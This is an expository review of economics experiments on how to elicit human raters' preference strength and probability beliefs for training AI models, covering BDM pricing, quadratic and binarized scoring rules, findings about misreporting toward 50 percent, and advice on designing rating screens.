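A choice between two answers shows which one the rater prefers, but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only the winners can always find the best model. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the spelling on two others. The second model wins two comparisons to one, and the record would be the same if the spelling mattered more than the medical error.

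They therefore asked five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelance raters, for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs of answers and reported that it took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than simply choosing. One pair with a high figure (6.34) consisted of a proper explanation of data structures and a bare spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low figure (0.13), both answers explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

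The amounts seem to carry real information. In one test, raters gave amounts for individual answers and also said which of two small sets of answers they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the set they preferred in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on wins and losses alone. This shows that the raters were fairly consistent, but not that their amounts were honest, since a rater who doubled every amount would have done just as well.

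The raters didn't have to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum say that real payments are difficult to arrange for language models, and they cite research in which real and hypothetical payments gave broadly similar values. The raters earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another, so their pay gave them no particular reason to state an honest amount, and there was no truth-eliciting mechanism for them to misunderstand.

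Other researchers have used BDM for AI products. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), people bid up to $15 to use the AI-written text they preferred, which comes close to a rater's task. The experimenters explained BDM to them but never carried out the trades, and they describe the bids as hypothetical or weakly incentivized. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people talked with four AI models and then bid up to $10 for a week's subscription to each. They bid $2.96 on average, and 18 percent of bids were zero. The experimenters told them afterwards that nobody could have a subscription.

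In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people paid real money for the chance to use an AI tool on a task with a 50-cent reward, so their bids mainly reflected how likely they thought they were to succeed. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, also used BDM throughout their experiment on competition between humans and AI, and removed anyone who got more than three comprehension questions wrong, which was just under 10 percent of would-be participants. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) used people's choices between job offers, rather than BDM, to estimate the value of AI help.

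None of these studies appears to have run BDM with real payments on raters comparing two answers, or to have checked raters' bids against a known value. This would be hard to do well because a rater has to read both answers before she can compare them, and by then she has little reason to buy either. She may also care too little about the subject. Someone with no illness might pay nothing to correct a dangerous dose in a medical answer, although the developer would care about it a great deal. Whitfill and Slocum treat the preferences they want to recover as the developer's, and a rater may not reveal those by honestly reporting what an answer is worth to her.

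A developer could instead offer something the rater might still want, such as a month's use of the model that wrote the better answer, and let her choose between that and various sums on a price list. Having raters buy would probably be safer than having them sell. Suppose prices run from $0 to $10 and a rater mistakes BDM for a first-price auction. As a buyer, she would offer half of what each item is worth to her, so values of $4 and $1 would become $2 and 50 cents, and the stronger preference would still look four times as strong. Whitfill and Slocum already divide each rater's figures by the spread of those figures, which would cancel the halving. As a seller, she would ask $7 and $5.50 for the same items, and the two preferences would look nearly equal.

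This correction works only if raters make that mistake consistently. The Athens students' prices were closer to guesses when they had to remember six letters, and raters may have to remember pages of guidelines while they compare long answers. Before relying on raters' bids, a developer could have them sell a few cards of known value during an ordinary shift. A quiz on the rules would be a weaker check, because most of the Athens students knew what they would be paid and still asked for the wrong price.

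## Do scoring rules get people to report the probabilities they believe?

A rater who picks answer A may be 55 percent or 95 percent sure that it is better, and the developer can't tell which from her pick. The developer could ask her for a probability and pay her with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives her the highest expected payment if she reports the probability she believes. Economists often use the quadratic scoring rule or a newer variant, the binarized scoring rule. When economists tested both rules on probabilities that participants already knew, many participants reported a different probability, especially when they could see exactly how the rule would pay them.

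### Why the rule squares the error

The obvious way to reward a good prediction is to pay in proportion to the probability it gave the actual outcome, but this encourages people to exaggerate their confidence. Suppose someone reports that an event has probability q and receives $8 × q if it happens and $8 × (1 − q) if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 80 percent, an honest report earns her $5.44 on average, while claiming to be certain earns her $6.40. Whenever she thinks the event is more likely than not, she earns the most on average by claiming certainty.

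The quadratic scoring rule, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950, penalizes the square of the error instead. It pays a − b(1 − q)² if the event happens and a − bq² if it doesn't, where a is the highest possible payment and b sets the size of the penalties. If she believes the chance is p, her expected payment is

a − b[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = a − bp(1 − p) − b(q − p)².

Her report affects only the last term, which leaves her worse off on average unless q equals p. Squaring works because each further step towards certainty helps her less if she is right and hurts her more if she is wrong. If she raises q slightly, she gains an amount proportional to 1 − q if the event happens and loses an amount proportional to q if it doesn't. Weighted by the probabilities she believes, the gain and loss are equal only when q = p.

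### Why cautious people report closer to 50 percent

This proof assumes that she cares only about her average payment. Here is what she would earn with a and b both set at $8 and a belief of 80 percent:

| Stated chance | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $7.68 | $2.88 | $6.72 |
| 0.7 | $7.28 | $4.08 | $6.64 |
| 0.6 | $6.72 | $5.12 | $6.40 |
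| 0.5 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |

If she reports 0.7 instead of 0.8, she gives up 8 cents on average but raises her lowest possible payment by $1.20. Many people would accept that trade. For example, if the value she gets from money grows with its square root, her best report is about 0.74. She would be hedging even though she fully understands the rule, and a developer could not infer her true belief without knowing how cautious she is.

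*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) removed this motive by paying with a chance to win a prize. Once the outcome is known, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the forecaster wins a fixed prize if her squared error is below that number. A report of 0.8 therefore wins 96 percent of the time if the event happens and 36 percent of the time if it doesn't.

She now gets either the whole prize or nothing, so misstating her belief can't raise her lowest possible payment. Cautious people and risk-takers both want the highest overall chance of winning, and an honest report gives them that. According to *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2010), an earlier version of the paper, this holds even for many people whose choices don't fit the standard theory of choice under risk, as long as they evaluate the probabilities correctly.

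### Early tests favoured the binarized rule

To compare the two rules, Hossain and Okui showed 153 students at Hokkaido University the contents of an urn of 100 coloured balls and asked for the chance of drawing a particular colour. After ten practice rounds, each student made one paid report under each rule. The typical (root-mean-square) error was about 10 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13 under the quadratic rule. Students who had been more cautious in a separate set of gambles distorted their reports more than other students did under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized rule, as the theory predicts.

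However, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) point out in *Replication* that the analysis left out some reports, including the least accurate 5 percent. They ran a similar experiment with 120 students in Melbourne and analyzed every report. Each student used only one rule, so nobody could guess that the experimenters were comparing two. Cautious students missed the true probability by 15 points on average under the quadratic rule and by 9 under the binarized rule. The other students showed no clear difference in accuracy between the rules.

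The Melbourne figures also suggest that the binarized rule removed the difference between cautious students and the others, but left all three groups reporting too close to 50 percent. Excluding the urn with equal numbers of each colour, honest reports would have been 32.5 points away from 50 on average. Under the binarized rule, the average was 25 points for cautious students, 23 for risk-neutral students and 21 for risk-loving students.

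### More information, fewer honest reports

Danz and colleagues examined this pull to the centre in an experiment in Pittsburgh. The students knew that the red urn had a 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 percent chance of being selected, and they reported that chance for a possible $8 prize in each of ten rounds. All of them heard that accuracy paid best, but five groups of about 60 students each learned different amounts about how the payment worked.

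One group had full information. As these students moved a slider to choose a report, the screen showed their chance of winning with each urn, and after each round they saw the chance they had earned. They gave a false report, meaning any number other than the stated chance, 41.5 percent of the time. These false reports were off by 17 points on average. About 85 percent of the students gave at least one, and the group did not improve over the ten rounds.

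The table shows how often each group reported falsely. The last column gives the share of reports that fell between the true chance and 50 percent, counting only rounds where the true chance was not 50 percent.

| What the group learned about payment | False reports, all rounds | True chance 50% | True chance not 50% | Pulled to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
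| Full information and a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Feedback only, first two rounds | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% |
| Feedback only, last two rounds | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% |
| Description without figures | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |

The group with no figures was told only that accurate reporting was best and that $8 was at stake. They could ask for the exact payment rule at the end, and one of the 60 did. They made false reports half as often as the fully informed group, and those reports did not lean towards 50 percent. Both groups had the same task, so confusion about what the experimenters wanted can't by itself explain the fully informed students' false reports.

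The description group heard how the computer would decide whether they won, but saw no worked figures. The computer would draw two random numbers. If the urn was red, they would win if their report was above the smaller number, and if it was blue, they would win if their report was below the larger one. This gives exactly the same chances of winning as the squared formula, and a mathematically minded student could have worked them out. The description group reported about as honestly as the group with no figures.

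The feedback group started with no figures, but after each round they saw the chance of winning that their report had given them. They began as honestly as the group with no figures, and within four rounds they were misreporting about as often as the fully informed group. Danz and colleagues take this as further evidence that knowing the incentives causes the bias towards the centre, but most of the extra false reports moved towards the nearer of 0 and 100 percent. Among reports made when the true chance was not 50 percent, these rose from 15.4 to 27.5 percent, while reports pulled towards the centre rose from 3.1 to 8.7 percent. One possible reason is that the feedback covered only the selected urn, which was usually the likelier one, and a more extreme report would have given a better chance of winning with that urn. The feedback group's results therefore support the claim that learning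 the incentives made people less honest, but offer little support for the claim that it pulled their reports towards the centre.

The students also revised their reports after seeing balls drawn from the urn, which is closer to forming a real belief. When the correct answer was between 15 and 35 percent or between 65 and 85 percent, 11.6 percent of the fully informed group's reports were exactly 50 percent, compared with 2.9 percent of reports from the group given no figures.

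In the direct test, 162 participants chose one of the pairs of winning chances, with no mention of beliefs. They knew that the first chance in the pair would count with a probability of 20 or 30 percent. At 20 percent, about half chose a pair that was too close to even and another fifth chose one that was too far from even, so at most 30 percent could have chosen the best pair. At 30 percent, at most 43 percent could have. Nobody told these participants which pair was best, so they had less help than the students who reported beliefs. But the result shows that most people did not prefer the best pair when they saw it among the others.

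The quadratic rule had the same problem. In online sessions with 60 participants per group, 39.2 percent of reports were false when people saw the payments and 25.6 percent when they didn't. How cautious people were in other gambles did not predict who misreported, but Danz and colleagues could not rule out caution as a cause.

### Miscalculation, hedging and tiny penalties

Students with the calculator entered what they believed the chance of red was and saw their overall chance of winning for every possible report, so they didn't have to combine the chances for the two urns themselves. False reports fell by about 13 percentage points in rounds where the true chance was not 50 percent, and those that remained no longer leaned towards the centre more often than away from it.

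From these differences, Danz and colleagues roughly divide the fully informed group's false reports in those rounds by cause. They attribute 38 percent to the task itself, because that share remained when students saw no figures, and 25 percent to a failure to combine the two chances, because the calculator removed that share. They attribute the remaining 37 percent to other features of the incentives, such as opportunities to hedge.

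The share due to miscalculation could be larger, because some students who had the calculator probably didn't use it well and still misjudged their chances. Among students with the calculator, those who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking misreported less. Scores made no difference in the fully informed group or the group with no figures. The estimate is also imprecise, because the calculator's effect was only borderline statistically significant.

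There is only one prize here, so a student can't hedge by trading a high payment for a safer one, as she could under the quadratic rule. But she may still want a similar chance of winning whichever urn comes up, and reporting 50 percent gives her a 75 percent chance either way. One student, who reported being risk-averse, mostly stuck to 50 for this reason. Another believed that the same 75 percent was "my best chance of making the most money", which is false unless the true chance is 50 percent. Their reports alone wouldn't show which student was hedging and which was mistaken.

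The students' answers to a final questionnaire suggest mistakes were common. In the fully informed group, 70 percent agreed that they had always given their most accurate guess, though only 15 percent had always reported the true chance. They were also more likely than the group with no figures to say they understood how their reports affected their pay. Some may not have wanted to admit misreporting, but others probably didn't realise they had done it.

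The penalties were too small to correct either habit, since a 10-point error cost only 8 cents on average. Someone who is 99 percent sure of red but reports 89 percent raises her chance of winning if the result is blue from 2 to 21 percent, while her chance if it is red falls only from 99.99 to 98.79 percent. The trade looks attractive, and it lowers her overall chance of winning by only one percentage point.

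Small penalties can't explain the direction of the errors, though. For a student who knows that the chance is 80 percent, reporting 90 carries the same penalty as reporting 70. The group with no figures faced the same penalties and mostly reported honestly. It seems more likely that the figures drew people's attention to the large improvement they would get if the unlikely outcome happened, and that the small penalties then gave them little reason to reconsider. Economists still disagree about how much of the misreporting is due to the rule and how much to the way experimenters present it.

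### A finding that disappeared

Misreports like these can change a study's conclusion. In 2007, Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found that men were more likely than women to choose competitive pay, partly because men were more confident of winning. Danz and colleagues repeated the study online with students from Santa Barbara. The students added up numbers and chose between earning 50 cents per correct answer and entering a four-person tournament that paid the winner $2 per correct answer. At the end, they stated their chances of having finished first, second, third or fourth. The binarized rule determined everyone's pay for these estimates, but only half the students saw the figures.

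Men entered the tournament more often in both halves. Among students who saw no figures, women put their chance of finishing first 15 percentage points below that of men with similar results. The gap in tournament entry was 26 points, and it shrank to 15 after accounting for confidence. This matches the original study. Among students who saw the figures, the gap in confidence was only 4 points, not statistically different from zero, and accounting for confidence did not reduce the gap in entry at all. A researcher with only this second group would have concluded that confidence did not help explain the gap in entry.

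The pull to the centre would produce this pattern. Men's stated beliefs were further from an even split across the four ranks, so they had further to move when the figures drew people towards it. But the two groups had only 74 and 68 students, and the 11-point difference between the confidence gaps is about 1.4 times its standard error. That difference could be due to chance, so the experiment illustrates how the instructions could reverse a conclusion but is only weak evidence that they did.

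Danz and colleagues also note that the original study used a simpler question, asking participants to guess their rank and paying them $1 if they were right. Recalde and Vesterlund used that question again in 2022 with 263 participants and also found a gap in confidence that explained part of the gap in entry.

### Has anyone confirmed the result?

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the Pittsburgh data and confirmed the bias towards the centre, which also held up in robustness checks. This makes an error in the original analysis unlikely, but because the data came from the same students, the reanalysis can't show whether other people would behave the same way.

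Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to collect new data by asking 140 people at a conference about the UK National Lottery, with and without figures on how the binarized scoring rule would pay them. Only eight took part, too few to support a conclusion.

*Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) offers some support from a different payment rule. It used a version of BDM to elicit beliefs and found that false reports became more common when participants saw the incentives. These participants spent as much time on the task as those who didn't see the incentives, so a lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon) compared several methods online, including the binarized rule and asking people without paying for accuracy, and found that the theoretical advantages of the paid methods did not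 always produce better data. Several earlier studies had found that paying for accuracy helped.

### Asking raters how sure they are

The participants were students and online volunteers, and none of them were comparing AI answers, so any conclusions about raters are inferences. A developer would also have to meet conditions that are easy to meet in experiments that use urns.

A scoring rule needs an outcome to score reports against. When no later event provides one, as with poems, the developer could use an expert panel's verdict. The rater would then do best by reporting how likely she thinks the panel is to prefer answer A, which may differ from how likely she thinks A is to be better.

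Scoring rules also require that the rater have no other stake in the outcome. Hossain and Okui warn that no scoring rule, including theirs, works if the person receives another reward that depends on the event and that the experimenter can't observe. For example, a rater might earn a separate bonus whenever answer A turns out to be correct. If an extra dollar matters less to her once she has that bonus, she would rather win the scoring-rule prize when A is wrong, so she understates her confidence in A. Paying only the highest-scoring raters would also distort reports, because each rater would then try to beat the others instead of maximizing her own expected score, and an extreme report might give her the best chance of winning.

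If raters behaved like the fully informed students, the developer would lose much of the information in their beliefs. Danz and colleagues estimate that reports moved 29 percent of the way to 50 when the true chance was 20 or 80 percent, and 15 percent of the way when it was 30 or 70. On average, a rater who believed 80 percent would then report about 71, and one who believed 70 would report 67, so their reports would differ by about 4 points when their beliefs differed by 10. The developer could not fix this by moving every report back away from 50, because some raters would have been honest and the correction would exaggerate their confidence.

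Experience might not help either. A rater who sees her bonus after every batch is in much the same position as the students in the feedback group, whose reports became less honest as they learned how they were paid. Raters may judge hundreds of pairs, while the students played only ten rounds.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precise answers with starker incentives. For example, the developer could ask the rater only which answer is correct and pay her a prize if she is right. This also gives her a stronger reason to read carefully. Suppose she is undecided between two answers, and reading them closely would make her 80 percent sure of one. Reading closely would raise her chance of the prize from 50 to 80 percent under the simple bet, compared with 75 to 84 percent under the binarized rule. Hartline, Li and colleagues proved more generally in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020)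 that when there is a single quantity to predict, the best rule for getting someone to gather information and report it honestly is a simple bet between two options.

A simple bet shows which answer a rater favours but not how sure she is. If the developer needs to know whether she is at least 80 percent sure, perhaps to decide which pairs to send to an expert, it could let her choose between $1 if her preferred answer proves correct and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of paying $1. A rater who is 95 percent sure and chooses the lottery lowers her chance of winning the dollar by 15 percentage points. Stating 80 percent instead of 95 under the binarized rule would lower it by about 2. A rater who is 81 percent sure loses only 1 percentage point by choosing the lottery, but her choice barely misleads the developer.

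## Is the payment rule at fault, or the way it is presented?

The Pittsburgh students who saw how the binarized scoring rule paid them were less honest than those who didn't. The rule itself may have caused this, or the slider, figures and instructions that came with it may have. Other economists have since tried the same rule with different screens and different people, and some found very little misreporting.

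### What people tell a partner

When someone reports 75 percent for an event that has a 60 percent chance, an experimenter can't tell whether that person was trying to win more or made a mistake. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, looked for the motive by having students at Ohio State University answer in pairs. The two students talked in a chat window and had to enter the same number, so a student who wanted to misreport usually had to tell their partner.

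The students also answered the same 11 questions alone. They ranged from the chance of drawing a red marble from a jar where 12 of the 20 marbles were red to probabilities that students had to update after seeing marbles drawn. The prize was $8. Of the 307 students, 122 saw how the binarized rule worked, 122 used a price list adapted to probabilities (explained below) and 63 heard no details of the payment rule. The table shows how many gave the right answer to two easy questions.

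| Question | Answered by | Price list | Binarized rule | No payment details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red marble (60%) | Individuals | 91.7% | 96.6% | 92.1% |
| Red marble (60%) | Pairs | 94.8% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Coin toss (50%) | Individuals | 91.5% | 84.8% | 93.7% |
| Coin toss (50%) | Pairs | 98.3% | 93.1% | 100% |

In Pittsburgh, by comparison, the fully informed students misreported 41.5 percent of the time. The Ohio students made many mistakes on harder questions, but they made them under every payment rule. After seeing two marbles drawn, more than 93 percent of pairs gave a wrong probability under each one.

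Two people independently read the chats for signs of manipulation. Under the binarized rule, 18 of 61 pairs at least once tried out numbers to see how the payment would change or departed from a belief they had stated, compared with 5 of 61 under the price list. Departures from a stated belief were rare, at 8 of 671 answers under the binarized rule and 3 of 671 under the price list. Healy's (2026) lecture notes, *ExpEcon Methods*, give even lower counts.

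Pairs mostly experimented with the numbers when they had little idea of the answer. One pair started at 90 percent on a question about whether other students knew the capital of Australia. They noticed that higher reports seemed to give better odds and settled on 100. They had apparently looked only at their chance of winning if those students did know.

A motive that nobody types won't appear in the chats, and having a partner may discourage dishonesty. The right answers to the two easy questions were 50 and 60 percent, which also left little room for people to shift their reports toward 50. Under the standard binarized rule, someone who moves her report from 60 to 50 raises her chance of winning by 11 percentage points if the less likely outcome happens and lowers it by 9 if the likelier one does. Moving from 80 to 70 looks much more tempting, because she gains 15 points and loses only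 5.

### Honest answers under a rule that rewards lying

Healy and Kagel also gave 60 students a linear rule, in which the chance of winning equals the probability they assigned to the actual outcome, so exaggerating raises their chance of winning. For the jar of marbles, an honest report of 60 percent wins 52 percent of the time, while a report of 100 percent wins 60 percent of the time. The experimenters didn't say which report was best, but students could work it out from the screen.

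Even so, 89.8 percent of individuals and every pair reported 60. Only two of the six individuals who misreported chose 100, the most profitable answer. Only 4 of the 30 pairs showed any sign of manipulation in their chats. Healy and Kagel suggest that people dislike lying, and some students may also have treated the question as a test with a right answer.

This result weakens the case both for and against the binarized rule. If most people report 60 percent under a rule that pays them to say 100, their honesty under the binarized rule doesn't show that its incentives were working.

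Honesty of this kind may not last. Healy cites a 1989 experiment by Nelson and Bessler in which people's reports under a linear rule and a proper one were similar in early rounds but differed in later ones. A rater who judges pairs of answers for months has far more time than the Ohio students had to learn which reports pay the most.

### Choosing between a bet and a lottery ticket

BDM can elicit probabilities as well as prices. A participant states the percentage chance, B, that an event will happen, and a computer draws a number W between 0 and 100. If W is no higher than B, she gets a bet that pays a prize if the event happens. If W is higher, she gets a lottery ticket with a W percent chance of the same prize.

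Reporting honestly is best for the same reason as when selling a card. If she believes the chance is 80 percent but says 60, a draw of 70 gives her a ticket with a 70 percent chance of winning instead of a bet she believes has an 80 percent chance.

A price list for probabilities works like the one for the cheeseburger, except that the bet replaces the burger and lottery tickets replace money. In the first row, she chooses between the bet and a ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning. The ticket's chance rises to 2 percent in the second row, and so on up to 100. The row where she switches to the ticket shows how likely she thinks she is to win the bet.

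To see what an error costs, write her belief p and her switching point q as fractions. The computer picks a row where she chose the bet with probability q. Otherwise it picks one where she chose a ticket, and those tickets win about (1 + q)/2 of the time on average. Her overall chance of the prize is therefore

qp + (1 − q)(1 + q)/2 = ½(1 + p²) − ½(q − p)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is half the size of the corresponding penalty in the binarized rule. A 10-point error lowers her chance of winning by half a percentage point, so the price list penalizes mistakes even less than the binarized rule does.

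The list does require less reasoning from her, though. Under the binarized rule, she must combine her own uncertainty about the event with the odds of the computer's lottery, a step that Healy and Kagel call subjective-objective reduction. They show that if someone doesn't do this, at least one rescaled version of the rule will give her a reason to misreport.

With a price list, a person only has to pick the option they prefer in each row. In theory, then, the list works for anyone who would reliably answer honestly under every version of the binarized rule, and for some who wouldn't.

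Healy's notes define believing an event is 60 percent likely as being indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and having a 60 percent chance of the same prize. By that definition, the list measures belief directly. But someone who dislikes betting on uncertain odds may switch early to the tickets, whose odds are known, and a developer would read this as lower confidence.

The computer can pick some rows more often than others. A developer who mainly wants to know whether raters are at least 80 percent sure could have it pick rows near 80 more often, which would increase the average penalty for errors there without changing the honest answer. Healy and Greg Leo have also proposed a list with three options per row, which would keep the weaker assumptions and restore the binarized rule's larger penalties.

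Experiments offer less guidance on which format people handle best. Healy and Kagel surveyed earlier comparisons and found none in which the binarized rule or the price list had done worse than an alternative, but nobody had compared the two directly. They count a 2016 experiment by Holt and Smith as one in which price lists did better than ordinary BDM, but Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, say that the same experiment found no significant difference between stating a number and using a list.

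A clock may also help, as it does in auctions. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* (Hao and Houser, 2012) compared two versions of BDM that the economist Edi Karni had proposed. In one, participants state a probability. In the other, the clock version, the ticket's chance of winning rises until participants prefer the ticket to the bet. According to Healy and Kagel, the clock version gave better results.

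### Paying for beliefs or just asking

All of these rules take time to explain, so a developer might prefer to pay raters a fixed amount and ask how sure they are. Burdea and Woon tested this with 470 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. These workers probably resemble raters more than undergraduates do, though they weren't judging AI answers. One group received a flat 20 cents for each part of the task, and the others could win 40 cents under BDM or the binarized rule. The instructions described each rule but didn't give the chances of winning for particular reports.

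| | Flat pay | BDM | Binarized rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known probabilities reported exactly | 59.5% | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Average error, in percentage points | 11.3 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| Payment questions answered correctly first time | 72% | 47% | 73% |
| Perceived difficulty, out of 5 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Time spent on payment instructions and quiz | 66 seconds | 156 seconds | 161 seconds |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The quiz questions had to differ between groups, so the quiz only roughly measures how hard each rule is to understand. However, the workers also rated BDM as the hardest.

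Skill with numbers mattered much more than the payment rule. Before the main task, the workers answered six simple probability questions, such as how likely a fair die is to land on an even number. Only 8 percent got all six right, and 18 percent got none. Among workers on flat pay with similar attention and education, those who got three or fewer right were 43 percentage points less likely than the rest to report a known probability exactly. Paying for accuracy did not clearly reduce this gap, although it seemed to help people without a college degree. Burdea and Woon note that an earlier laboratory study by Burfurd and Wilkening found that differences in probabilistic reasoning mattered more under complex payment rules.

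Payment made more difference when workers couldn't calculate the answer. They reported how sure they were about four political and historical claims, such as whether more Americans worked in coal than in solar power. Compared with flat pay, the binarized rule reduced reports of exactly 50 percent by about 8.5 percentage points and increased reports on the correct side of 50 by about 9. When workers judged whether someone else had answered correctly, reports of exactly 50 fell by about 14 points. Reports moved away from the centre, the opposite of what happened in Pittsburgh. Burdea and Woon suggest that payment encouraged people to form a belief instead of settling for 50.

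A later experiment, *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026), was less favourable to paying. It found that the binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than asking without paying for accuracy. BDM also reduced accuracy, but by less. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the research, people who were good with probabilities made smaller errors under BDM, but not under the binarized rule. People who found BDM difficult often tried harder, which improved their answers.

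These experiments may understate how much payment can help, because nobody has much reason to lie about a die or a jar of marbles. People do have other motives on political questions. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, surveyed Americans about inflation before and after the 2024 presidential election, and offered to pay a random subset for accuracy. Democrats and Republicans on flat pay gave very different forecasts, and the gap reversed when political control changed. Accuracy payments reduced the gap by about 70 percent. These preliminary results suggest that payment may be more useful for political answers, where a rater might want to support her own side, than for arithmetic.

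Payment can also change what people do before they answer. In *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, paying for accuracy improved people's estimates of public school spending but didn't change their estimates of earnings by type of degree. The spending answers clustered at certain values, which suggested that people had looked the figure up, and encouraging another group to use a search engine had much the same effect as paying. An economist who wants to know what people already believe would see these searches as contaminating the data, but a developer who wants raters to check facts might welcome them.

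### More boxes, different beliefs

Reports can also change when the payment rule stays the same. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, asked 101 people in a Swiss laboratory how likely they were to have ranked first in a randomly chosen group of four. Half divided 100 percent between ranking first and not ranking first, and the others divided it among all four ranks. Zihlmann told both groups that their payment depended only on the percentage they gave for ranking first, which was true. He paid both under a binarized rule and said that accuracy paid best, without showing the figures.

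On average, people with two boxes gave themselves a 38 percent chance of ranking first, while those with four boxes gave themselves 22 percent. One person in four ranks first, so accurate beliefs would average 25 percent. The two-box group looked clearly overconfident, but the four-box group's average was not statistically distinguishable from 25 percent.

Zihlmann explains this with a simple formula:

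reported belief = (1 − α) × underlying belief + α × default.

The default is an even split across the boxes, and α is the weight people give it. The default for ranking first is 50 percent with two boxes and 25 percent with four. Random assignment should make the two groups' underlying beliefs equal on average, so any difference in their reports comes from the default. The reports differed by about 16 points and the defaults by 25, which gives an α of 0.64. That implies an average underlying belief of about 15.5 percent, which would make these people underconfident.

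The same thing happened on other questions, including one where Zihlmann split an urn into two without changing the probability of the urn participants were asked about.

| Question | People | Default with each layout | Average report with each layout | Weight on the default (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the computer select urn A? | 104 in a laboratory | 33% or 50% | 46% or 50% | 0.26 |
| Did I rank first of four? | 101 in a laboratory | 25% or 50% | 22% or 38% | 0.64 |
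| Will a football match end in either of two results? | 415 bettors | 50% or 67% | 54% or 62% | 0.45 |
| Will inflation be between −2% and 2%? | 2,477 people in Germany | 20% or 43% | 6% or 9% | 0.13 |

The German central bank ran the inflation survey and did not pay for accuracy. The other three groups had incentives to be accurate.

People seem to rely on the default when they are unsure of the answer. In the urn task, those who said they were less certain gave reports closer to the default. Zihlmann thinks people need incentives to report truthfully, but that incentives can't guarantee a truthful report matches the underlying belief, so he doesn't regard this as a failure of incentive compatibility. Someone may have no exact probability in mind and use the boxes to help construct one.

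The formula makes the strong assumption that the average α is the same in both layouts and for every belief, although people may rely less on the default when they are nearly certain. It also corrects an average report better than an individual one, since some people may ignore the default altogether. Because α ranged from 0.13 to 0.64, a developer couldn't use a value from one task to correct reports in another.

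### Why the experiments disagree

Healy and Kagel ran a further experiment online to find out why their results differed so much from those in Pittsburgh. They recruited about 100 American adults for each of five groups. Four groups each saw one of two rules, the price list or the binarized rule. Two of them saw it on the screen where they answered, and two saw it only in the instructions. The fifth group was given no details. According to Healy, the share of people who passed a short comprehension test ranged from 86 percent in the group with the binarized rule on the answer screen to 98 percent in the group given no details.

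Healy and Kagel conclude that the Pittsburgh result is sensitive to the interface, but they ask people not to say that it fails to replicate. They changed the participants, illustrations, instructions and calculator, and had participants type a number instead of clicking on a slider. They also scaled down the binarized rule so that it paid about as much as the price list, which halved the effect of each report on the chance of winning. Any of these changes could have made people more honest, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

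A slider makes it harder to enter an exact number, but the Pittsburgh group that saw no figures also used one, and its false reports didn't lean towards 50 percent. Burdea and Woon used a slider for their numeracy questions too. Accepting answers within two points of the correct one raised the average score only from 3.1 to 3.4 out of 6, so imprecise clicking explains few of the errors.

The choice of participants doesn't explain much by itself either. Danz and colleagues found that people who saw the payments made more false reports, both online and in the laboratory.

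The payoff figures are a more likely cause, perhaps together with the layout. Healy and Kagel point out that the true probability was displayed small on the Pittsburgh screen and changed each round, so the payment information may have distracted people from it. The scaling could matter too, because it halves the tempting 15-point gain from moving a report from 80 to 70. It also halves the penalty, but that was already small.

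The difficulty of the question may explain why payment details help in some experiments and hurt in others. Healy's notes suggest that the details get in the way when the answer is obvious but may focus people's attention when it isn't. In the Ohio experiment, pairs who heard no details did very well on the jar and the coin, but 73 percent got it wrong when they had to update a probability after one marble, compared with 60 percent under the binarized rule and 54 percent under the price list. Burdea and Woon's results fit this pattern, since the binarized rule made no difference for known probabilities but moved people away from 50 on questions that required judgement. One exception is a harder question about a median, on which the Ohio pairs with no details did better than those with the price list.

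### What to put on a rating screen

Comparing two AI answers is more like answering the harder questions in these experiments than reading the contents of a jar. So the Pittsburgh results are a less certain guide to raters than they first appear, and the number of boxes could affect raters' reports a good deal.

Suppose a rater is 80 percent sure that answer A is better, and gives the default the same weight as people did in Zihlmann's urn task. With boxes for "A is better" and "B is better", she would report about 72 percent. If the developer added a box for "equally good", the default would fall from 50 to 33 percent and she would report about 68 percent, even if she thought a tie was impossible. A developer who changed the layout between two batches could mistake this for a change in raters' confidence. It would be safer to keep the layout fixed, or to show one of two layouts at random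 and use the difference in reports to estimate α for that task.

Healy recommends using a price list for probabilities and explaining it in the opening instructions or an optional pop-up window, not on the answer screen. He also suggests asking how likely it is that one randomly chosen person will do something, instead of what share of people will do it. A rater might have a range of beliefs about how many experts on a panel would prefer answer A, but the chance that one randomly chosen expert would prefer it is a single number.

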